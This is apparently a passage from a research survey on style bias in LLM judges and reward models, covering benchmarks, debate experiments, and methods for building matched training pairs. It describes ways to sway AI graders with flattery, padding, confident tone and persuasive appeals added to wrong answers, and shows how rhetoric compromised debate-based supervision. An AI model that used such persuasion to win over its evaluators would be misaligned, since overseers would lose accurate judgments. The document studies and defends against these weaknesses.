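To find out where the reward models' preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how strongly the amount of a cue correlated with the verdict on the rewritten pairs. The average correlation was +0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people, so the models tended to favour answers with more of a cue, while people slightly favoured those with less. Annotators had favoured lists and jargon only modestly in the models' training data, and the team concludes that reward models can turn a small imbalance in their data into a much stronger preference. That is plausible, though correlations alone can't establish it. People also liked jargon less in the rewritten pairs than in the training data, perhaps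 because the rewriting made it stand out, whereas jargon in ordinary answers often comes with other qualities.

Human votes are an imperfect standard, because rhetoric sways people too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They studied debate, a proposed way of supervising AI in which two models argue opposite sides so that each exposes the other's mistakes. The models argued about who was guilty in a detective story. In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used padding, jargon, logical fallacies or anchoring (fixing an early impression in the reader's mind). Each of 369 people judged one debate.

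The rhetoric moved verdicts towards the side using it by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). That side was sometimes accusing an innocent suspect. No single technique had a statistically significant effect, although the estimates were all between 7 and 11 points. The team had kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six LLM judges and pushed none the other way, so ordinary padding or jargon may have less effect on people.

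### Stability and recognition of substance

A judge that ignores the content of the answers can pass every stability test. If it gives every answer 7 out of 10, changing an answer's style will not change its score. Similarly, a pairwise judge that always chooses the first answer has a bias sensitivity rate of zero for any cue written into the answers, as long as their order stays the same.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, therefore combine three measures in SciStyleBench, a benchmark for judges of scientific ideas. They took 600 ideas from machine learning conference papers and made 15 versions of each. Some versions change only the style, for instance by adding padding, grand claims or overconfidence. Others change the substance by removing the supporting detail, introducing a flaw in the logic or adding useful information. The rest mix the two. The measures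 are:

- Style bias index: how much a judge's scores move when only the style changes. The formula uses both a plain version and a neutral paraphrase as references, but the plain scores cancel out. What remains is the average gap between the restyled version and the paraphrase, so lower is better.
- Substance recognition rate: the share of pairs in which the judge gives a higher score to the version with better substance.
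- Adversarial win rate: the share of crossed pairs in which a strong, plainly written idea scores higher than a weak one in persuasive language.

A judge that gives every answer a 7 gets a perfect 0 on the style bias index. It also gets 0 on the other two measures, where 0 is the worst score, because they count a tie as a failure.

OpenReviewer, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned to review scientific papers, came close to this. When Ji and colleagues gave it background literature from the idea's field, its style bias index was only 0.078, but it scored 0 on both of the other measures. It hardly ever gave two versions of an idea different scores, whether they differed in style or in substance.

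Four general models averaged 0.566 on the style bias index, 0.504 on substance recognition and 0.554 on the adversarial win rate, meaning that they scored the strong, plain idea higher in 55% of crossed pairs. Some of the other 45% were ties, so we can't tell from the win rate how often the judges preferred the weak idea, and we shouldn't expect random scoring to produce a win rate of 50%.

The models also differed widely around the average. With no background literature, Qwen3.5-4B had an adversarial win rate of 0.94, while Llama-3.1-8B had one of 0.01. Qwen3.5-27B was more stable than Qwen3.5-4B, with a style bias index of 0.31 against 0.78, but it recognised better substance much less often, at 0.51 against 0.86. More frequent ties may explain some of this. A developer who chose between the two on stability alone would still have picked the worse judge of substance.

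The style bias index probably overstates the bias. It averages scores for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity, and clarity scores changed the most. Padding makes an idea less clear, so a lower clarity score can be correct. Two annotators checked a sample of the restyled ideas and considered about 90% of them equal in scientific quality to the originals. For the most heavily hyped versions, this fell to 82.5%.

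Small changes in scores can still affect which ideas get funding or further work. When Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas, restyling changed 4.6% of the top five and 15.9% of the top 30.

### Crossing style with correctness

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) introduced LLMBar, an early benchmark that tests whether judges prefer substance to style. For some of the hardest pairs, a weaker model followed the instruction while a stronger model answered a similar but different one, so the stronger model's answer tended to look better even though it didn't follow the original instruction. Judges based on ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Falcon did worse than chance on the hard pairs, and the best judge based on GPT-4 was well behind human experts.

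A low score on such pairs could mean that style misled the judge or that the questions were too hard for it. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) separates these two causes by testing the judge on the same answers in different styles. It has 1,327 questions on general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety, each with a good answer and a bad one. Both answers come in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullets. This gives nine comparisons per question.

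| | Bad answer: short | Bad answer: detailed | Bad answer: formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer: short | normal | hard | hard |
| Good answer: detailed | easy | normal | hard |
| Good answer: formatted | easy | easy | normal |

The good answer is more polished than the bad one in easy comparisons, equally polished in normal ones, and less polished in hard ones. Accuracy on normal comparisons therefore measures how well the judge tells good answers from bad when their styles match. The gap in accuracy between easy and hard comparisons measures how much style affects its choices.

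One example concerns Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. A reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". Lengthening the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

The best reward model on the benchmark in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, was right in 89.0% of easy comparisons but only 46.6% of hard ones. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that a later model in the same series did much better. Some judges seem to prefer plain answers. SOLAR-10.7B, for example, did better on hard comparisons than on easy ones.

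An overall score can rise while a judge becomes more dependent on style. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) tested a new way of turning a model's internal representation into a score. With the small model Phi-3.5, overall accuracy rose from 58.0% to 59.8%, but accuracy on hard comparisons fell from 34.7% to 21.1%. The overall gain came from the easy and normal comparisons.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
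|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| Phi-3.5, standard design | 79.1 | 60.2 | 34.7 | 58.0 |
| Phi-3.5 with AdaJudge | 92.2 | 66.0 | 21.1 | 59.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 |

The highest recent RM-Bench scores leave less room for this problem. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists an overall accuracy of 92.8% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and 91.5% for its own method with Qwen3.5-27B. The overall figure is the average of accuracy on easy, normal and hard comparisons, so the Skywork model must have got at least 78% of the hard ones right, even if it made no mistakes on the others. But RM-Bench varies only length, detail and formatting, so a judge could do well on it and still be swayed by warmth or confidence.

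### Persuasive language in wrong solutions

Mathematics is well suited to testing persuasion because persuasive remarks don't change whether a solution is correct. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write faulty solutions to problems from six benchmarks, then added seven kinds of persuasive remark. Some appealed to the judge's earlier decisions, the judge's role as a fair grader, majority opinion, an expert's approval or sympathy. Others flattered the judge or stressed the writer's effort. Fourteen judges scored the solutions from 0 to 5.

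Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge was vulnerable to persuasion. For the four judges they report in most detail, mentioning effort raised the average score in 23 of 24 combinations of judge and benchmark. Appeals to earlier decisions raised it in 22, but pleas for sympathy did so in only seven. Larger models weren't reliably harder to persuade, whereas the larger generative judges that Zhou and colleagues tested were.

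The effects were small, however, and the analysis makes them look more consistent than they were. It counted any rise as a success and left out the cases in which scores fell when it averaged the effect of each kind of remark. Even with those cases left out, the strongest kind raised scores by only 3.55%, or a little over a tenth of a point. GPT-4o's scores fell in 28 of 42 combinations, and claims of majority support lowered them on all six benchmarks.

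The judges' original scores are more worrying, because the failure to penalise mistakes inflated the scores more than the rhetoric did. Before any persuasion, the four judges gave the faulty solutions average scores between 2.6 and 4.4 out of 5. Some partial credit may have been fair, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's average was above 4 on four of the six benchmarks.

The team also had Qwen 2.5 14B choose between two solutions, with persuasion added to only one of them. The most effective kind raised that solution's win rate from 36% to 42%. Nearly all of the increase came from pairs that had been ties, and the other solution's win rate hardly changed. Here too, the persuasion seems to have mattered most where the judge had no clear preference. Combining two kinds of persuasion had a larger effect, and the most effective combination raised the scores this judge gave by 6% to 11%.

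### How current models do

Most of the judges above are old. Lukassen and colleagues ran 12 tests on newer ones: Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Qwen3.8-27B, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol. They called a judge biased on a test only if it clearly reacted wrongly to at least 5 in 100 prompts beyond what would be expected by chance.

LLM judges have almost stopped preferring an answer because of its position, which was one of their best-known faults. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6% of the new models' verdicts beyond chance, compared with 37% and 21% for two models from 2024. Claims of majority support and the names of famous models did not bias any of the new models. Emotional tone still swayed them, as did a citation on the better answer. All five new models marked the better answer down when it was padded, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded padding.

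Overall, the new models reacted wrongly to 8.6 to 11.3 more prompts in 100 than expected by chance. The figure for GPT-4o, from 2024, was 8.7, so the average hasn't improved even though particular biases have. On questions with definite answers, the cues lowered the new models' accuracy from 94–98% to 77–84%.

Other recent work found less bias towards long answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and measured a verbosity bias below 0.011 for every one. Despite this low bias, the judges' agreement with the correct verdicts on a set of hard questions varied widely, with a kappa of 0.31 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for GPT-5.4.

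The drop in accuracy that Lukassen and colleagues found may also overstate the problem. When their questions had definite answers, both answers in a pair were correct, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent. Padding it or rewriting it in an angry or fearful tone could remove that advantage, so a judge that changed its verdict may have been right. Some of the emotional rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict, while others changed almost none. Lukassen and colleagues note that only human judgments of the same pairs could show whether the judges were reacting to the tone or to a real loss of clarity.

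## Building matched examples

A developer who finds that a judge favors answers with a friendly tone, for example, can try to correct this bias by training the judge on matched pairs. The choice of pairs matters because some kinds leave the bias in place and others teach the opposite bias.

### Four answers and six pairs

The four answers below are all to the earlier boiling-water question. Two are right and two are wrong, and each pair has one plain answer and one polished answer.

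| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Lower, by roughly 1 °C per 300 metres. Air pressure falls with height, so steam bubbles can form in cooler water. | Great question! It's definitely lower, by roughly 1 °C per 300 metres. Air pressure falls with height, so steam bubbles can form in cooler water. Just ask if you'd like tips for cooking up there! |
| Wrong | Higher, by roughly 1 °C per 300 metres. Air pressure falls with height, so steam bubbles can only form in hotter water. | Great question! It's definitely higher, by roughly 1 °C per 300 metres. Air pressure falls with height, so steam bubbles can only form in hotter water. Just ask if you'd like tips for cooking up there! |

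The wrong answers differ from the right ones in only a few words, and both polished answers have the same additions. The four answers make six pairs:

- One aligned pair: the right, polished answer against the wrong, plain one.
- One crossed pair: the right, plain answer against the wrong, polished one.
- Two substance pairs: right against wrong, with both answers plain or both polished.
- Two tie pairs: polished against plain, with both answers right or both wrong. The label is a draw.

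A small calculation shows what a judge can learn from each kind. Suppose its score for an answer is

score = *a* × substance + *b* × polish

where substance is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and polish is 1 for a polished answer and 0 for a plain one. Compare three judges with different weights (*a*, *b*). The judge with weights (1, 1) rewards polish as much as substance, (2, 0) ignores polish, and (3, −1) punishes it. The table gives the margin by which each judge prefers the better answer or, for tie pairs, the polished one.

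| Pair | Margin | Rewards polish (1, 1) | Ignores polish (2, 0) | Punishes polish (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | *a* + *b* | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Crossed | *a* − *b* | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Substance | *a* | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Tie | *b* | 1 | 0 | −1 |

On the aligned pair, all three judges have a margin of 2, so no number of aligned pairs can tell them apart.

The three judges' margins on the crossed pair are 0, 2 and 4, which give Bradley-Terry losses of 0.69, 0.13 and 0.02. The judge that penalises polish has the lowest loss, so training on crossed pairs alone favours it. That judge picks the correct answer to the boiling-water question, but it would also lower a correct answer's score for being friendly.

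Substance pairs carry no information about *b*, since both answers have the same polish. The judge that penalizes polish has the lowest loss on them only because its weight on substance is larger. A judge with weights (3, 0) would do equally well.

Only the tie pairs single out the judge that ignores polish. They need a different loss, because neither answer should win. Srivastava and colleagues use the average of the losses for the two possible winners:

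tie loss = −½ [log σ(*d*) + log σ(−*d*)]

where *d* is the gap between the two scores. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the gap is zero, and rises to 0.81 when either answer leads by one point. Tie pairs aren't enough by themselves, because a judge that gives every answer the same score also satisfies them. Together with substance pairs, they teach the judge to reward substance and ignore polish.

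A balanced mixture of aligned and crossed pairs can also do this. With *a* fixed at 2, the average loss over one pair of each kind is 0.13 if *b* is 0, and 0.18 if *b* is 1 or −1. Ordinary preference data tend to contain more aligned pairs than crossed ones, so adding crossed pairs can balance them. But unlike with tie pairs, the developer would have to know how many to add for each cue, and adding too many would push *b* below zero.

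A real judge's score is more complicated than a sum of two terms. A judge might reward a friendly tone only when the answer is right, so it makes sense to include tie pairs where both answers are right as well as ones where both are wrong.

A tie label is also correct only if the cue is irrelevant. A warm and a cold reply to the person whose mother had a stroke are not a tie, because warmth earns some credit there. The developer could instead pair the attentive reply with a copy that has one more sentence of sympathy.

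### The origin in edited film reviews

Training on matched pairs predates LLM judges. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) used it for programs that classify film reviews as positive or negative. These programs often rely on irrelevant features, such as the film's genre. The team asked crowdworkers to edit each review so that its verdict reversed, while keeping it coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and a rating of three stars to eight. The original and the edited review share a genre and most of their wording, so the features they share can't predict the label.

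The edits had patterns of their own, however. The team trained a small neural network on the original reviews, on the edited ones and on both:

| Trained on | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Edited reviews | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

BERT, a larger pretrained model, was less affected by the change from one kind of review to the other. Still, the figures suggest that developers should add matched examples to ordinary data rather than replace ordinary data with them.

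A review could also be minimally edited in more than one way. Kaushik and colleagues gave each review to two workers and measured how much their edits overlapped. Of the places that either worker changed, both changed about 42% in the shortest reviews and 16% in the longest. A long chatbot answer probably gives a rewriter at least as much freedom, and so more chances to change something by accident.

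Over four weeks, the team inspected every edited review and rejected about 2%. For a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, three other workers checked each pair, and the team discarded about 9% of the data. The study cost $10,778, at 65 cents per edit and 15 cents per check. Developers of LLM judges now have language models do the editing, so they can produce hundreds of thousands of pairs, too many for people to read them all.

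### Adding a cue and taking it out again

A language model told to change one thing in a text usually changes others too. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos when it rewrites a text. If a developer compares an original that contains typos with a friendlier rewrite, the rewrite may score higher because of its corrected spelling rather than its tone.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. For a friendly tone, the procedure would be:

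1. Start with a plain answer and ask the model to make it friendlier and change nothing else.
2. Ask the same model to take the friendliness out of the result, again changing nothing else.
3. Compare the judge's scores for the two rewrites, leaving out the original.

Suppose a judge gives the original 5.0 and would add 0.4 for better spelling and 0.3 for friendliness. The friendly rewrite also has better spelling, so it scores 5.7, and comparing it with the original would put the effect of friendliness at 0.7. The second rewrite has the better spelling but isn't friendly, so it scores 5.4, and comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of 0.3.

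In symbols, let *R* be the judge's score, *y* the original answer, and Re(*y*, 1) and Re(*y*, 0) the rewrites that add and remove the cue. For an original without the cue, the estimated effect is

*R*(Re(*y*, 1)) − *R*(Re(Re(*y*, 1), 0))

If the original answer already has the cue, the steps run in reverse. Reber and colleagues average over both kinds of original, because adding a cue to plain answers may not have the same effect as removing it from polished ones.

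This average is provably correct under two conditions. The rewriter's unwanted changes must not depend on whether it adds or removes the cue, and they must affect the score by the same amount whether or not the cue is there. Typo correction probably meets the first condition, but changes in length often don't. Making an answer friendlier tends to lengthen it, and removing the friendliness shortens it again, so the two rewrites still differ in length.

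Reber and colleagues designed the method for measuring judges, where errors in individual pairs can cancel out over a large sample. In training, however, each pair has its own label, so the judge learns something false from a faulty pair. The two rewrites still make a better pair to label as a tie than an original and its rewrite, because both rewrites carry the rewriter's habits.

The rewriting instruction also has to describe the cue precisely. Bharadwaj and colleagues, who used double rewriting for their test pairs, asked for a longer answer with nothing else changed. A model can hardly lengthen an answer without adding padding or content. In one of their sample pairs, the longer version of a sentence about the benefits of exercise adds advice to exercise for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, a stress hormone. People who prefer that version may want the added information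 rather than the length.

The instructions for vagueness change the substance outright. One asks for a broad overview that mentions many aspects without enough detail. The other asks for more depth on the most relevant aspect, at about the same length. The two answers form a substance pair, and the judge should prefer the specific one.

For their training pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote only once. They took existing preference pairs in which neither answer had the cue and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. This gave them 500 to 1,000 crossed pairs per cue but no tie pairs. Only the rejected answers carry traces of GPT-4o's rewriting, so a judge could learn to penalize those traces as well as the cue. Having GPT-4o rewrite the chosen answers too, without adding the cue, would have reduced this risk.

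### Changing one quality at a time

These methods require a list of cues to correct, and a developer may not know which ones a judge has picked up. Srivastava and colleagues' method, Crome, avoids this problem by editing only the qualities that should matter.

For each question in a set of ordinary preference pairs, Gemini 2.0 Flash lists five such qualities. It then rewrites the rejected answer to improve one quality, or the chosen answer to worsen one. Each rewrite forms a pair with the original answer, and the direction of the edit determines which of the two is labeled better. With five qualities and two answers, each original pair yields ten new ones, which are meant to be substance pairs.

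In one example, a user asked for a table of two causes of global warming. To reduce accuracy, Gemini replaced the explanation that greenhouse gases trap heat with the claim that they "make the sky brighter". To worsen the format, it turned the table into running text. Layout is part of the task here because the user asked for a table, though it is usually a surface cue.

Other edits to the same answer changed more than they should have. The version meant to be less clear lost its explanation of how greenhouse gases warm the planet, so it is also less complete. The version meant to be less concise gained a statement about cleared forests that contradicts the sentence before it. The labels are still correct, since both versions are worse than the original, but a judge can't learn from these examples how much clarity or conciseness matters on its own.

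Editing a quality can also change a surface cue. A more complete answer is usually longer, so a judge could learn to reward length. Srivastava and colleagues therefore add tie pairs. Without rewriting anything, they present two answers to one question as answers to an unrelated question. For example, any two answers about boiling water are equally useless to someone asking how to renew a passport, so they should tie whatever their length, tone or layout.

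The team considered two obvious ways to make ties. One is to paraphrase an answer, but this may change the content by accident, and the changes in style may not resemble the differences between real answers. The other is to rewrite the worse answer in its own style so that its content matches the better one's, but they found that the content didn't match exactly.

Unrelated questions avoid these faults, but they produce ties only between useless answers, where substance is 0 on the grid. A judge could learn to ignore polish when an answer is off topic and still reward polish when the answer is relevant.

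Finally, the team removes pairs from which the judge would learn little. A baseline reward model, trained only on the original preferences, estimates the probability that an answer wins. The team keeps the pair if this estimate is more than 0.2 away from the label, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie. This removes pairs that the baseline already gets right with more than 80% confidence. If the baseline were the judge with weights (1, 1), its probabilities would be 88% on the aligned pair, 50% on the crossed pair and 73% on the substance and tie pairs. The filter would remove the aligned pair and keep the others, which can correct this judge.

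The same filter can concentrate labelling mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 new pairs are mislabelled, and the baseline is confidently right about 70% of the other 950. The filter removes those 665 pairs. If the baseline disagrees with all 50 wrong labels, the filter keeps those pairs, and the mislabelled share rises from 5% to 15%. Srivastava and colleagues mention further automatic checks, such as scoring fluency, but a fluent pair can still have the wrong label. The final training set is typically about 3.5 times the size of the original, which had about 60,000 pairs.

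### Writing a new answer instead of editing

A model can also write a new answer to the same question that deserves the opposite label. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) do this in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* for judges that decide whether a single answer meets one criterion, such as being correct. Training examples for such a judge usually come from different questions, so they differ in many ways and the judge may not learn which difference decides the label. Two answers to the same question with opposite labels leave fewer differences that could explain the label.

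DeepSeek-V3.2 receives a question, an answer and a criterion, and writes a new answer meant to have the opposite label. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, then checks the pair by comparing the two answers twice, once in each order. The pair is kept only if DeepSeek-R1 picks the answer that meets the criterion both times. Otherwise, DeepSeek-V3.2 tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. Both orders of each accepted pair go into the training data, so the judge can't learn to favour an answer because of its position.

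The sizes of the training sets imply that about 91% of the original answers got an accepted partner. The share ranged from 85% for correctness to 99% for whether a text reads as AI-written. The answers without one were probably harder cases, so the pairs will include too few of those.

Zangooei and colleagues chose an auditor other than the model they were training, citing earlier research that found independent verifiers the most reliable. But the auditor and the writer are both DeepSeek models, so they may miss the same errors.

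The auditor also checks only the label, not whether the answers are otherwise alike. In Zangooei and colleagues' own example, which concerns how to pickpocket a stranger, the two answers differ in style and length, although the paper describes both as fixed within a pair. The original answer has 33 words and reads like the rules of a game, with conditions such as standing within 10 feet of the target. The new one is a formal refusal of 48 words, which begins "I cannot and will not" and ends by offering advice on personal safety. A judge could label both correctly just by recognising the wording of a refusal. It might then approve an answer that opens with a refusal and goes on to give instructions. A brief, blunt refusal would have been a closer match.

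Zhou and colleagues also have a model write new answers, but they aim for crossed pairs. They start with an ordinary preference pair, keep the chosen answer unchanged, and have GPT-4o write further rejected answers to the same question. Each should be plausible and well formed, with a subtle factual or semantic error and a prominent surface cue, such as confident phrasing or a citation. GPT-4o then verifies the results, and the team discards any instance where the chosen answer is no longer better.

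The new answers may differ from the chosen one in structure and coverage, as well as in the error and the cue, because they are not edits of it. GPT-4o also adds the cues only to answers that are meant to be rejected, so a judge can lower its loss by treating confident phrasing as a sign of error. This is the problem with crossed pairs in the calculation above.

Their test pairs had stricter controls. For every cue except length, they started from pairs in which the weaker answer was at most twice as long as the better one, and the checker was a stronger model than the rewriter, Gemini 2.0 Flash. For each of the seven style cues, between 291 and 397 of the 500 pairs passed the check, which removed about a third overall. Some of the removed pairs may have had sound rewrites, since the checker might have disagreed with the human label even on the original pair.

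### Finding faults in the pairs

The table shows what kinds of pairs these methods produce and how their developers filter the pairs. It lists double rewriting as a way to make tie pairs, although Reber and colleagues use it only for measurement.

| Method | What the model or developer does | Kind of pair | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reber and colleagues | Adds a cue, then removes it | Tie | None for single pairs |
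| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Adds a cue to the rejected answer | Crossed | Neither answer had the cue before |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Raises or lowers one quality | Substance | Baseline is unsure or wrong |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Swaps in an unrelated question | Tie | Baseline has a clear preference |
| Zangooei and colleagues | Writes an answer with the opposite label | Substance | Second model agrees in both orders |
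| Zhou and colleagues | Writes a polished answer with a subtle error | Crossed | The writer checks its own work |

Letting one model write and verify the same pairs causes two problems. If GPT-4o misses a subtle error it wrote, it may pick the polished answer, and the team will discard the pair. The training set then loses some of the errors most likely to fool a judge. If GPT-4o has learned something false, it may write a true statement as the supposed error and then accept the pair with the wrong label. Verifying with an unrelated model should reduce both problems.

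Another common fault is that the weaker answer is too easy to reject. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the size of the adjustment from a pair is proportional to 1 − σ(margin), where the margin is the judge's score for the better answer minus its score for the weaker one. This factor is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.02 at a margin of 4. A strong judge will learn almost nothing from a weaker answer that says greenhouse gases brighten the sky. It will learn more from subtler errors, but the writer and the verifier are also more likely to label those incorrectly.

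Length needs its own check because most edits change it. The simplest check is to count how often the better answer is longer. If it is longer in 70% of pairs, the developer can add or remove pairs until the figure is close to 50%.

A more general check is to hide the substance and see whether a simple classifier can still predict the label. Kaushik and colleagues did something similar with their sentence pairs, which were labeled by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The label should depend on both sentences, but a classifier given only the second was right about 69% of the time on the original data. When they trained it on the combined original and edited data, it did little better than guessing. A developer could check a judge's training pairs by giving a classifier only the length, layout and tone of each answer. If it can pick the winner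 from those features, the judge can use the same shortcut.

People still need to read a sample of the pairs without seeing the intended labels. They should judge which answer is better and, separately, whether the two differ in anything besides the intended change. Even if a reader finds no faults in 100 randomly chosen pairs, up to 3% of all pairs could still be faulty (at 95% confidence), or 6,000 in a set of 200,000.

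Disagreement between readers can be informative too. Three people voted on each of Bharadwaj and colleagues' test pairs, and the team scored a unanimous vote as 100% agreement and a two-to-one split as 67%. Random votes between two answers would average 75%. After excluding ties and three-way splits, the team found 71.9% agreement for length and 74.1% for siding with the user, which is close to random. Such votes are weak evidence for which answer is better, but they are roughly what one would expect if the two were equally good. Agreement was highest, at 85.7%, for vagueness, where the two answers differed in substance. It was also fairly high for list structure, at 80.7%, probably because people share a liking for lists. High agreement therefore can't prove that a pair differs in substance, but it is a good reason to check the pair again before labelling it a tie.

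## Training reward models on matched examples

The loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, partly determines what a reward model learns from matched pairs. Developers can add these pairs to ordinary preference data and keep the usual loss. They can also add a separate loss for ties, or use a loss that compares one good answer with several polished bad ones.

### What each loss rewards

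The standard preference loss is −log σ(*m*), where *m* is the better answer's score minus the worse one's. Training lowers this loss in small steps, changing each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss. For the simple judge in the last section, whose score is *a* × substance + *b* × polish, *m* is *a* − *b* on a crossed pair. Each step therefore raises *a* and lowers *b* by a step size times 1 − σ(*a* − *b*).

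The tie loss acts on the gap *d* between the scores of two answers that should score the same. Each step shrinks the gap by an amount proportional to σ(*d*) − ½, how far the judge's predicted preference is from 50%. On a tie pair, the gap is *b*. The table shows a judge that starts with weights (1, 1) and takes steps of size 1.

| Steps taken | *a* (crossed pair) | *b* (crossed pair) | *a* (tie pair) | *b* (tie pair) |
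|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 1.77 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 2.08 | −0.08 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

By the fourth step, the crossed pair has taught the judge to punish polish. More training would lower *b* further, because a bigger lead always means a smaller loss. The tie pair works more slowly but stops at zero. It teaches nothing about substance, so Srivastava and colleagues combine the two losses:

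total loss = (sum of −log σ(*m*) over preference pairs) + λ × (sum of tie losses over tie pairs)

The number λ sets how much the ties count, and they use λ = 1. Their printed formula has a minus sign before the tie term, which would reward large gaps, but the surrounding text describes the opposite, so the minus sign must be a misprint.

Zhou and colleagues use a contrastive loss called InfoNCE for their reward models. It compares a good answer, with score *s*₊, with the original rejected answer, *s*₋, and any number of polished bad answers, *s*ᵢ:

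loss = −log [ e^(*s*₊/τ) / (e^(*s*₊/τ) + e^(*s*₋/τ) + Σ e^(*s*ᵢ/τ)) ]

The temperature τ sets how much a gap of a given size affects the loss. With a single bad answer and τ = 1, the formula is the ordinary preference loss.

Suppose the good answer about boiling water is right and plain, one bad answer is wrong and plain, and the other is wrong and polished. A judge with weights (1, 1) scores them 1, 0 and 1. At τ = 1, the good answer's share is e / (e + 1 + e), or 42%, and the loss is 0.86. The loss falls to 0.24 with weights (2, 0), which give polish no weight, and to 0.07 with weights (3, −1), which penalize it. Because the loss is lowest when polish is penalized, InfoNCE has the same weakness as crossed pairs unless some of the good answers are polished too.

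### A few hundred crossed pairs per cue

Bharadwaj and colleagues kept the ordinary loss. They took four trained reward models, built on versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each on 500 to 1,000 crossed pairs for a single cue. For lists and jargon, they added 250 examples from Chatbot Arena to keep the data closer to normal use. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged, and made three passes through the data.

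After training, the models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of the test pairs, down from 39.4%. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, hardly changed. The table gives the changes in percentage points for each cue.

| Cue | Change in how often the model prefers the cue | Change in disagreement with people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
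| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| List structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Disagreement clearly fell only for vagueness and jargon. The vagueness pairs differ in substance, so with those pairs the models were learning to recognise substance rather than to ignore a surface cue. Without vagueness, the average improvement drops from 6.9 points to about 3.

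Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. With only 100 test pairs per cue, both rises could be chance, but crossed pairs should cause such rises. Before training, the models favored neither cue more than people did, so training pushed their preference for each cue below the human level. A developer who had first compared the models with people could have avoided correcting for either cue.

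After training, the models chose the longer answer much less often, but their rate of disagreement with people barely changed. Training had reduced their general preference for long answers without making them much better at identifying when people preferred one.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained on a pool of 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness, leaving out lists and sycophancy. Disagreement fell by 3.6 points for length, 15.1 for jargon and 17.9 for vagueness, close to the results of separate training. RewardBench accuracy fell by about 0.9%.

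### Several polished wrong answers at once

OffsetBias, a training set that Park and colleagues released in 2024, was an early use of crossed pairs for judges. Its rejected answers contain serious errors but look good on the surface. Bharadwaj and colleagues' four reward models were trained on Skywork-Reward-Preference, a collection that included OffsetBias. Those models still disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs, so adding one such dataset to a larger mixture had not solved the problem.

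Zhou and colleagues compared OffsetBias with their own training data, which pairs each good answer with polished wrong answers as well as the original rejected one. They trained reward models based on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For comparison, they also trained the same models on ordinary pairs with a hinge loss, which stops adjusting the model on a pair once the better answer's score leads by a set margin.

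They also trained a reasoning judge based on Qwen2.5-7B. They first trained it to imitate GPT-4o's assessments, 100 for each cue, and then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts and deducted half a point for incorrectly formatted output. They trained the comparison judge the same way, but without the biased examples.

The table gives percentages. JudgeBench is a benchmark of answer pairs from difficult evaluation datasets.

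| Judge | Training data | Bias sensitivity rate | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy with cue added | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 33.3 | 77.0 | 56.9 | 60.9 |
| | With OffsetBias | 29.6 | 77.4 | 60.9 | 61.4 |
| | With Zhou and colleagues' examples | 12.2 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 58.3 |
| Reward model, Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary | 31.2 | 79.8 | 60.0 | 60.6 |
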